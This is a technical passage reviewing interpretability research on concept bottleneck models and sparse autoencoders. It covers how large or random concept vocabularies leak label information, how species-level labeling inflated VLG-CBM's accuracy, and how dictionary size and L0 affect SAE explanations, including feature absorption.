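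Some of the lost accuracy comes from the list of concepts, which may not be enough to determine the label. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a side channel, a direct path from the image to the label predictor, for whatever the concepts omit. But they noted that the side channel may also carry information about a listed concept, in which case correcting the concept no longer corrects all the information the model uses about it.

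A side channel improved accuracy in one robot experiment, where the concepts listed only the six foot types that appeared in training but 40 percent of the test robots had other types. The standard CBM got 77.6 percent right, while the CEM, whose vectors act as a side channel, got 85.8 percent. After corrections, the gap shrank to about two points, at 85.7 and 87.6 percent. An ordinary network without concepts got 88 percent, so the side channel recovered most of the accuracy but was no more accurate than a model with no explanation.

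Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga has argued that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that it can be harmless. They ask researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. This is easier with an explicit side channel than with leakage through the scores, because researchers can switch the channel off and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

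Concept trees allow leakage but show where it occurs. A decision tree first sorts the images using only yes-or-no answers. If a group still contains several labels, the tree may split it further using soft scores. For example, if goldfinches and yellow warblers end up in the same group, the next condition might be "yellow belly above 0.87". A reader can see from this condition that the named concepts did not separate the two species, and the extra condition makes the explanation longer. Without such splits, the tree would be shorter but would have to give every bird in the group the same label.

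## Concept vocabularies large enough for random concepts to work

Training can add information about the label to a concept score, but leakage can also occur with untrained concepts. If the vocabulary is large enough, even the scores for randomly chosen concepts together contain nearly everything the network has computed about an image, and the label predictor can learn to extract it.

Concept vocabularies became large once researchers started generating them with language models. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to describe each class and kept 50 concepts per class, or 10,000 for the 200 bird species. They then used CLIP to score how well each image matched each concept. With plenty of training images, choosing at random from GPT-3's suggestions for each class worked almost as well as their selection method. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy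 was 85.1 percent with random selection and 85.7 percent with their method. With one training image per class, the gap was wider, at 59.2 and 63.0 percent.

### Random words as concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced attributes from GPT-3 with random concepts, each a string of one to five words from the whole English vocabulary. CLIP scored every bird photograph against each string, and a linear classifier used the scores to identify the species. With 512 strings, the classifier was as accurate as with 512 GPT-3 attributes. With 256 it was almost as accurate, but with 64 its accuracy fell sharply.

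They also tried phrases that combine random colors with the word "wings". These phrases at least describe birds, but they resemble one another. They did worse than random words in a large vocabulary and better in a small one. So a large vocabulary seems to work because its phrases differ from each other, whether or not they relate to birds.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found the same on 100 classes of everyday photographs. One model used meaningless strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts. Another used terms from Roman law, and one of its explanations lists "jurisprudentes" as a reason for its decision. Both models classified more than 85 percent of the images correctly.

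### Copying a classifier with meaningless scores

A small example shows how random concepts can work. Suppose a network's activation for a photograph consists of two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and an ordinary classifier computes the score for "goldfinch" as $3a_1 + a_2$. Suppose also that two invented concepts, "teapot" and "Tuesday", have the scores $a_1 + 2a_2$ and $2a_1 - a_2$. These add up to $3a_1 + a_2$, so a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that gives each concept a weight of 1 matches the classifier exactly, and its explanation is "teapot plus Tuesday". Any other pair of concepts would also work with suitable weights, as long as neither score is a multiple of the other.

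With "teapot" alone, the best copy of the classifier is $a_1 + 2a_2$, which misses the original score by $2a_1 - a_2$. If the two numbers vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the original score has a variance of 10 and the copy has an average squared error of 5, so the copy leaves half of the variation unexplained.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Let the activation $z$ consist of $d$ numbers, and let $\lambda_{\max}$ be its variance along the direction in which it varies most. Each of $k$ random concepts has a score that is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Take any linear classifier $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, and let $E(k)$ be the expected squared error of the best linear copy that receives only the concept scores. If the activations vary at least a little in every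 direction, then

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d.$$

The proof reduces the error to a distance. Let the rows of a matrix $W_c$ hold the weights that define the concepts. A copy that puts weights $\tilde{w}$ on the concept scores acts on the activation with the weights $W_c^\top \tilde{w}$. Its constant term can remove any average error, which leaves the variance of the difference between the two scores. That variance is at most

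$$\lambda_{\max}\lVert w - W_c^\top \tilde{w} \rVert^2.$$

For any $\tilde{w}$, $W_c^\top \tilde{w}$ lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the concept directions. The smallest possible value of $\lVert w - W_c^\top \tilde{w} \rVert$ is therefore the distance from $w$ to that subspace. Because the directions are random, the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, so the projection of $w$ onto it has, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The remaining $1 - k/d$ is the average squared distance, as a fraction of that squared length. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the directions almost certainly span the whole space, and the distance is zero.

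The 18-layer network used in many of the bird experiments has activations of 512 numbers. The bound falls to 7/8 of its no-concept value with 64 random concepts, to half with 256, and to zero with 512. If the activations vary equally in all directions, these fractions are also the exact shares of the classifier's variation that a copy misses on average.

Yan and colleagues had guessed that random words work because CLIP represents them as nearly perpendicular directions, which preserve an image's information when there are as many directions as numbers in the activation. The theorem shows that any 512 directions preserve this information, even if they aren't perpendicular, as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

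Tapli and colleagues describe the same problem as two layers collapsing into one. In many recent CBMs, the concept layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_c$ and the final layer multiplies the result by another matrix, $W_F$. Together these are a single multiplication by $W_F W_c$, which, with enough concepts, can equal any matrix an ordinary linear classifier might use. They therefore add a nonlinear step to the computation of the concept scores, and report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. But a nonlinear step doesn't necessarily remove information from the scores, so the scores from a large vocabulary could still leak information.

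They also recommend running every CBM, whatever its design, with irrelevant concepts as well as relevant ones. Accuracy with the irrelevant concepts is a random-vocabulary baseline, and only accuracy above it can count as evidence that the concepts' meanings matter.

### Activations that fill only part of their space

The theorem doesn't fully explain why 256 random words did almost as well as 512, since its bound still allows half of the original error. One reason is that a classifier only has to give the correct species the highest score, so it can tolerate fairly large errors in the scores. Another is that real activations don't vary equally in all directions.

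Suppose an activation has three numbers, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, which always have the form $(z, 2z, 3z)$. A random concept might have the score $0.5a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3$, which equals $4.5z$. Dividing the score by 4.5 gives $z$, and therefore all three numbers. One meaningless concept is enough to recover the activation because the activations lie on a line.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generalize this argument. Suppose every activation lies in a flat $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a list $z$ of $m$ numbers. The $K$ random concepts have the scores $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix and $\sigma$ is any reversible function. If $K$ is at least $m$, the activation can almost certainly be recovered exactly:

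$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c).$$

Here $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by $PU$. A label predictor can reconstruct $a$ this way and then apply the original classifier. If activations of 512 numbers lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random concepts would be enough to reproduce every decision.

Real activations more plausibly lie near a curved surface. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a known result about how many random projections are needed to approximately preserve the distances between points on a surface. The number grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of $d$, and strongly curved surfaces need more. Decoding the scores may then require a nonlinear classifier. The researchers acknowledge that some networks' activations may not lie near such a surface.

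Their experiments are consistent with the argument. They fixed a set of random concepts, trained only the final classifier, and repeated this with larger and larger sets on four image datasets, including the birds. As the sets grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a separate linear decoder reconstructed the original activations with less error. CBMs with real concepts, drawn from three sources, did only marginally better than CBMs with the same number of random concepts.

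### A limit of five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that one can learn little about a CBM's concepts from its accuracy unless something limits how many of them the model can use. They limited the connections between concepts and classes rather than the size of the vocabulary, because a small vocabulary might lack concepts that some classes need. To measure these connections, they introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class. To reach a given NEC, they trained the final layer with a penalty on its weights, adjusted the penalty until the count was close to the target, and deleted the smallest remaining weights.

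They compared three kinds of concepts at an NEC of 5: random directions, concepts from the label-free CBM (LF-CBM), and concepts from their own method, VLG-CBM. LF-CBM, an established method from 2023, trains a linear concept layer to imitate CLIP's scores. VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from an object detector. The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

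| Concepts | Birds, network trained on birds | Birds, CLIP's image network | ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.91 | 25.37 | 41.49 |
| LF-CBM | 53.51 | 31.35 | 60.30 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 | 60.38 | 73.15 |

On the first network, random concepts beat the established method by 15 percentage points. They also did far better than the classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues trained on people's answers about each photograph, which reached 37.5 percent. The limit reduced the effect of a large random vocabulary but didn't remove it. For each species, the final layer can still use whichever five of the 512 random directions happen to separate it best from the others. There are about 290 billion ways to choose five, so specifying the choice can take 38 bits, which an NEC of 5 doesn't count. The comparison with LF-CBM may also favor the random concepts because there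 were more of them to choose from. The LF-CBM that De Santis and colleagues later built for the birds had only 208 concepts in its vocabulary.

Random concepts did much worse in the other two columns, so a random-vocabulary baseline has to come from the same network and dataset as the model being tested.

When training doesn't limit how many concepts a model uses, people often shorten an explanation by showing only the most important ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird images by keeping only the five largest weights for each species and checking whether the prediction changed. It changed for 49 percent of the images with LF-CBM, 81 percent with the method of Yang and colleagues, and 98 percent with that of Yan and colleagues. With VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5, it changed for 0.12 percent.

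A list of the top five concepts from any of the first three models would have left out much of what determined the decision. The test may exaggerate the problem a little, because the five concepts with the largest weights for a species aren't always the five that contribute most for a particular photograph. Still, changes this frequent mean that a short list from a model with thousands of active weights omits much of what the model uses.

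### Concepts labeled only on their own classes

VLG-CBM, which looked like a solution in 2024, can be accurate even with random concept names. With its original concepts and an NEC of 5, it came within one percentage point of the unrestricted network, which classified 76.70 percent of the bird photographs correctly, and it did much better than random concepts. De Santis and colleagues then replaced all its concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and reran the original code. The accuracy was still close to the unrestricted network's, and the model needed only about 1.5 concepts per decision.

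The reason is how VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model first lists candidate concepts for each species. Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for anything matching a phrase, then searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for that photograph's species. VLG-CBM marks all other concepts as absent in the training data.

Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for the painted bunting and no other species. The detector marks it as present in some photographs of painted buntings, perhaps because the word "bird" matches. In photographs of the other 199 species, the label is always "absent". The concept layer can predict these labels well only by recognizing painted buntings, so the score for "bird pizza" becomes a score for the species. If a phrase is on the lists for two species, one more phrase is enough to tell them apart, so one or two concepts per decision suffice.

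Real concept names have the same problem. If "green back" is on the list for only one species, its score will also tend to identify that species, and green-backed birds of other species will count as examples without green backs. The explanation would look sensible, but a reader could not tell from it whether the model had looked at the bird's back. A single answer can be enough to reveal the species here, whereas the species-level labels of Koh and colleagues revealed it through a combination of 112 answers.

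The limit on NEC could not prevent this. It stops the final layer from reconstructing the activation from hundreds of meaningless scores, but it does not restrict what a single score contains. The labeling procedure had put information about the species into individual concepts, and counting concepts does not reveal it, even when the count is five or one.

De Santis and colleagues repaired the method by having the detector search every photograph for every concept. Accuracy then fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and it again depended on how many concepts the model could use. With few concepts per decision, real concepts did slightly better than random ones. They estimate that the repair would take about 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet, which helps explain why anyone would label concepts class by class.

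The repaired model still classified 69.12 percent of the birds correctly with about five concepts per decision. Srivastava and colleagues had obtained almost the same accuracy, 68.91 percent, from random directions under a slightly different limit. The repaired model's concept scores also agreed poorly with the detector's own labels, averaging 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 535 concepts for 512 numbers, the vocabulary was large enough that, by the theorem, an unrestricted final layer could have copied the network's classifier perfectly. Most of the accuracy therefore probably didn't come from the concepts' meanings.

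### Counting concepts for each decision

The figure of 1.5 concepts is a number of contributing concepts (NCC), the measure that De Santis and colleagues proposed because NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. For one image and one class, let $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots \ge u_K$ be the absolute contributions of the $K$ concepts, from largest to smallest. The number of concepts needed to reach a share $\tau$ of the total is

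$$n_\tau = \min\{\,n : u_1 + \dots + u_n \ge \tau\,(u_1 + \dots + u_K)\,\},$$

and $\mathrm{NCC}_\tau$ is the average of $n_\tau$ over all images and classes. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95, so the count stops once the concepts make up 95 percent of the total. With $\tau = 1$, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero. The remaining 5 percent is a small remainder within the final layer, and it could decide a close call between two species.

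The difference between the measures matters most when there are few classes. For skin lesions, which have seven classes, the CBM that De Santis and colleagues built used 29 concepts at an NEC of 5 and reached 69.4 percent accuracy. At an NCC of 5, it used 47 concepts and reached 72.8 percent. For the 200 bird species, the gain was only about one percentage point.

That CBM, called M-CBM, gets its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4.1 names each concept and labels about 1,000 images for it. De Santis and colleagues drew these images from across the classes to keep the labels from revealing the class. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM classified 73.70 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 69.12 percent for the repaired VLG-CBM and 76.67 percent for the unrestricted network.

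Comparing M-CBM's concepts with random ones tests them better. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM reached 72.54 percent accuracy, 3.6 percentage points more than the random directions of Srivastava and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because the two groups trained their models separately, but the unrestricted networks were almost equally accurate. M-CBM's real advantage may be larger, because it had only 278 concepts to choose from, while the random model had 512.

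De Santis and colleagues also ran M-CBM with random words as concepts. The real concepts did better than the random words when the model used three to five per decision. At ten or more, the difference mostly disappeared, so a ten-concept explanation from this model is much weaker evidence that the concepts' names matter. De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, since random words still do far better than chance. They call the concept prediction a black box because nobody has a systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended.

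An additional experiment by De Santis and colleagues shows that species accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. They replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an openly available model that gave the concepts vaguer names and worse labels. On the birds, agreement between the concept scores and the labels fell from 0.90 to 0.74, but accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell only from 73.7 to 71.4 percent. On ImageNet, agreement declined by a similar amount, but accuracy fell from 72.2 to 56.8 percent. They suggest that the bird data may be more prone to leakage because distinguishing 200 species takes less information than distinguishing 1,000 classes.

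### Replacing the learned classifier with the true rule

Researchers can check this more directly when they know how the concepts determine the label. Schmalwasser and colleagues used computer-drawn pictures of objects whose shape, color and texture together define 36 classes, so random guessing is right about 3 percent of the time. They trained several CBMs and measured each one's accuracy twice, first with the final classifier it had learned and then with the true rule, such as "red, striped and square". If each score measures the concept it is named after, the true rule should work just as well as the learned classifier.

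| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy with learned classifier (%) | Accuracy with true rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 |
| Correct labels with 25 percent random errors | 100 | 98 |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 100 | 21 |
| LF-CBM, labels from CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| LF-CBM, labels from DINOv3 | 100 | 78 |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 100 | 4 |

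The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case because it could fit whatever the scores contained. The true rule was fixed, and it did little better than guessing with VLG-CBM's concepts.

Random errors in the labels did almost no harm, while errors from the labeling models did a great deal. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that mistakes cancel out during training if they are unrelated to the network's activations. But if a labeling model marks "boat" whenever water is present, the concept layer learns to detect water under the label "boat".

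VLG-CBM's 4 percent is an extreme result. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and often failed to recognize shapes drawn on a white background, so its labels for birds are probably better. The test also requires knowing the true rule, which nobody does for most real photographs. For those photographs, researchers would need reliable concept labels for at least a sample of images to find out whether a score for "striped" responds to stripes.

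## Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

A large dictionary can make explanations from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) look short, much as a large vocabulary can make a concept bottleneck model accurate whatever its concepts mean. The usual measure, L0, counts the latents active on an input but not the total number in the dictionary.

### Training an SAE

For an activation $a$ with latents $h$ and reconstruction $\hat{a}$, training an SAE minimizes the loss

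$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each latent's direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every latent, which would change nothing else.

The penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore drop it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose L0 directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this allots the same number of latents to simple and complicated inputs. A variant called BatchTopK avoids this by keeping an average of $k$ latents per input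 across a batch.

In all these designs, researchers choose the dictionary size, and they set L0 either directly or through $\lambda$. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses four times as many latents as there are numbers in the activation, then picks the $\lambda$ that brings L0 closest to 50.

### Five attributes with ten values each

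Suppose a network describes objects by five attributes, such as color and shape, and each attribute has ten possible values. The network has one direction for each value, and an object's activation is the sum of its five directions. An SAE with one latent per value needs 50 latents, of which 5 are active for each object. An SAE with one latent per combination of all five values needs $10^5$ = 100,000 latents, of which 1 is active. An SAE that groups four of the attributes into two pairs, with one latent for each combination within a pair and one for each value of the fifth attribute, needs 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 latents, of which 3 are active. All three dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly.

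Training favors the combinations because they have a lower penalty. If the 50 directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the five separate latents each have a value of 1, so the penalty is $5\lambda$. The direction of a combined latent must also have length 1, so its value is $\sqrt{5}$ and the penalty is about $2.24\lambda$.

If objects have five attributes with ten possible values each, a dictionary with one latent per value has 50 latents, and five are active for each object. A dictionary with one latent per combination has 100,000 latents, and only one is active for each object. The second description looks simpler, but specifying an object takes $5 \log_2 10 \approx 16.6$ bits either way, and someone has to work out the meaning of 2,000 times as many latents. If all combinations are equally common, each of these latents is active for only one object in 100,000, so there are few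 examples to learn from. The active latents also no longer show that two objects are both red, unless the reader knows which 10,000 latents include red.

In the extreme case, every possible activation has its own latent. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one latent active at a time, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the ordinary training objective leads to this extreme. As the dictionary grows, the best solution divides the data more finely, until activations share a latent only if they point in the same direction.

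Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but they make the same trade. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and fitted a formula for the share of the activations' variance that an SAE with $n$ latents and $k$ active ones fails to explain:

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

This measure of accuracy is 42 percent with 131,072 latents, 32 of them active, and 41 percent with 16.8 million latents, 8 of them active. A dictionary 128 times as large can therefore make the explanation of an activation look a quarter as long at about the same accuracy.

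### Bits per token

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit which of the $D$ latents it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its value, which takes $B$ bits. The length per activation is therefore at most

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A language model computes one activation at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). For an SAE trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, L0 is 65, $D$ is 25,000 and $B$ is 7, so the code takes up to 1,405 bits per token. The activation has 768 numbers, and sending them at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

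For comparison, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so naming one of these latents takes 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but its formula adds 7 and 1,999, which gives 2,006. With the corrected total, the SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but the one-latent code is 43 percent longer than the SAE's instead of ten times as long, and it is much shorter than the raw activation.

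The comparison also favors the SAE because its code explains only 93 percent of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing. A sender allowed the same error could round the 768 numbers much more coarsely, which in theory takes at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$ = 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits per token. The SAE's 1,405 bits is also an upper limit, so it isn't clear that its code is shorter at equal accuracy.

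None of these figures includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that its length becomes negligible with enough data, because the sender transmits it only once. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take about 134 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending raw activations at 7 bits per number, so the total saving exceeds the length of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. Researchers train SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens, so the dictionary adds little to the total over a whole dataset. But the code for a single text of 128 tokens takes about 180,000 bits, and the dictionary needed to read it is about 750 times as long.

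A short description of a network's activations also does not necessarily explain them. Someone who has GPT-2 can recompute every activation exactly from the input text, which takes less than 16 bits per token to store. The text is therefore by far the shortest description of the activations, but it reveals nothing about how the network represents the text.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each latent separately. Among SAEs that meet this condition and have the same error, they recommend the one with the shortest code. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments of digits, while large dictionaries with few active latents learned nearly whole digits that resembled images in the data. The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents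 looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The code lengths again omitted the dictionary, and including it would favor smaller dictionaries.

Later work includes the dictionary in the total again. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for every dictionary entry used to represent any of the data. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the dictionary once, along with the active latents, their values and the remaining error. It also groups latents into blocks that become active together. For example, naming 40 active latents out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits, but if the latents come in blocks of four, naming the 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, even though L0 is 40 in both cases. Blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions of activations from DINOv3, an image network.

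### When one more latent shortens the code

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to show when this is worthwhile. Suppose two features, A and B, each occur in 10 percent of inputs. An SAE can produce the same reconstructions with two latents, one for each feature, or with three latents that are never active together, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both".

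If a share $p$ of inputs has both features, splitting lowers L0 from 0.2 to $0.2 - p$. When the sender encodes each latent separately, the average code length changes from $2H(0.1)$ to $2H(0.1 - p) + H(p)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability $q$.

| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
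|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is lower with three latents in every row. The code length is shorter with three only if the features occur together in more than about 2.5 percent of inputs, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. In that case the third latent represents a real pattern in the data. Storing its direction in the dictionary also takes 5,376 bits for GPT-2. In the last row, the saving of 0.253 bits per token would offset this after about 21,000 tokens.

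### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE finds a complete list of a network's basic features, meaning features that cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same penalty for each and varying the number of latents from 768 to 98,304. The table shows five of these SAEs. The last two columns are calculated from their figures using the method above, at 7 bits per number.

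| Latents | L0 | Reconstruction error | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 4 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 17 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 66 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 264 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 528 |

In these SAEs, the extra latents mostly reduced the error rather than L0. As the dictionary grew 32-fold, from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, L0 hardly changed, but the code became 31 percent longer.

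To find out what the extra latents contained, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent is novel if adding it reduces the smaller SAE's error. If the error increases instead, the smaller SAE already had similar information, and the latent is a "reconstruction latent" that can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. There were too many combinations to test, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a GPT-2 latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

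Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so its dictionary was missing information.

Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0. The paper is inconsistent about their effect on the error, which fell on average according to one figure caption and generally rose according to another. Some of these latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

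Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It describes each direction with an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E. To check these decompositions, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

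L0 counts the Einstein latent as one item, although a reader could describe it as six items. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts may leave out much of what distinguishes a latent. The meta-SAE's training also rewards sparsity, so the parts may themselves be compounds. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields the basic features, if there are any, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task.

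### Latents with missing cases

A larger dictionary can also leave gaps in the general latents that remain. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent was active on words that start with S, but not on "short", for which a separate latent was active instead.

The direction of the "short" latent included a small component that represented starting with S. Switching the latent off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction. The "short" latent therefore represented the first letter in place of the latent for S, which they call feature absorption.

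The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data containing four features. The first occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature occur only together with the first, just as "short" always starts with S. One latent for each feature would give an L0 of 0.40. Instead, the SAE learned one latent for "first feature without the second" and another whose direction was the sum of the two features' directions. This reconstructs the data equally well with an L0 of 0.35.

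To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to recognize each word's first letter from the activation. They then counted how often the classifier recognized the letter but the SAE's latents for that letter missed it because another latent had absorbed it. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common with larger dictionaries and lower L0. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

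An explanation that lists "starts with S" therefore looks like a general statement, but the latent means "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words". As in Schrenk's reading of the law about tigers, a short phrase stands for a list of exceptions that nobody counts. Chanin and colleagues warn that this matters most when someone relies on a latent to detect every case of a behavior such as deception.

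Dorrell proves that in an idealized version of SAE training, the best solution never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. For example, it can't contain both a latent for "short" and a latent for "starts with S" that is active whenever the "short" latent is. The absence of such hierarchies from a dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the network has none.

### Nested dictionaries

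Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss to prevent absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Its main loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. In their largest experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, $m$ took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. If the first latent skipped the word "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word poorly, and the loss would rise.

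At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent compared with 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train. Both SAEs have the same L0, so L0 does not reflect the difference in how reliable their latents are.

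Nesting has not solved every problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still aims to reduce redundancy and make the latents' meanings more stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random starting points on Pythia-160M, a small language model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement between the runs at an L0 of about 32 was 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs, 0.78 for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest latents, and 0.82 for SAEs with the original penalty. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list absorption, splitting and instability between runs among the failures of SAEs.

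Most of the evidence on absorption also comes from spelling. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, both measure absorption on the first letters of words. Researchers use first letters because the correct answer is known for every word. It is less clear how often SAEs absorb broader ideas, for which there is no such set of correct answers.

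### Choosing L0

Even at a fixed dictionary size, a lower L0 (fewer active latents per input) can make the latents harder to understand. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, it mixed features that tend to occur together, because one latent could cover part of several features. Training favored this incorrect dictionary because its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to 5 active latents.

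Latents also mixed in features that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Every latent was affected when L0 was too low, but many were still correct when it was too high.

To find a suitable L0 for real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how similar the directions in a dictionary are, since mixtures that share features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. For two small language models and dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the measure suggested an L0 of around 200. Small groups of latents were also best at detecting known properties of text at that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. An SAE with an L0 of 50 may therefore look four times as simple as one with an L0 of 200 partly because its latents are mixtures.

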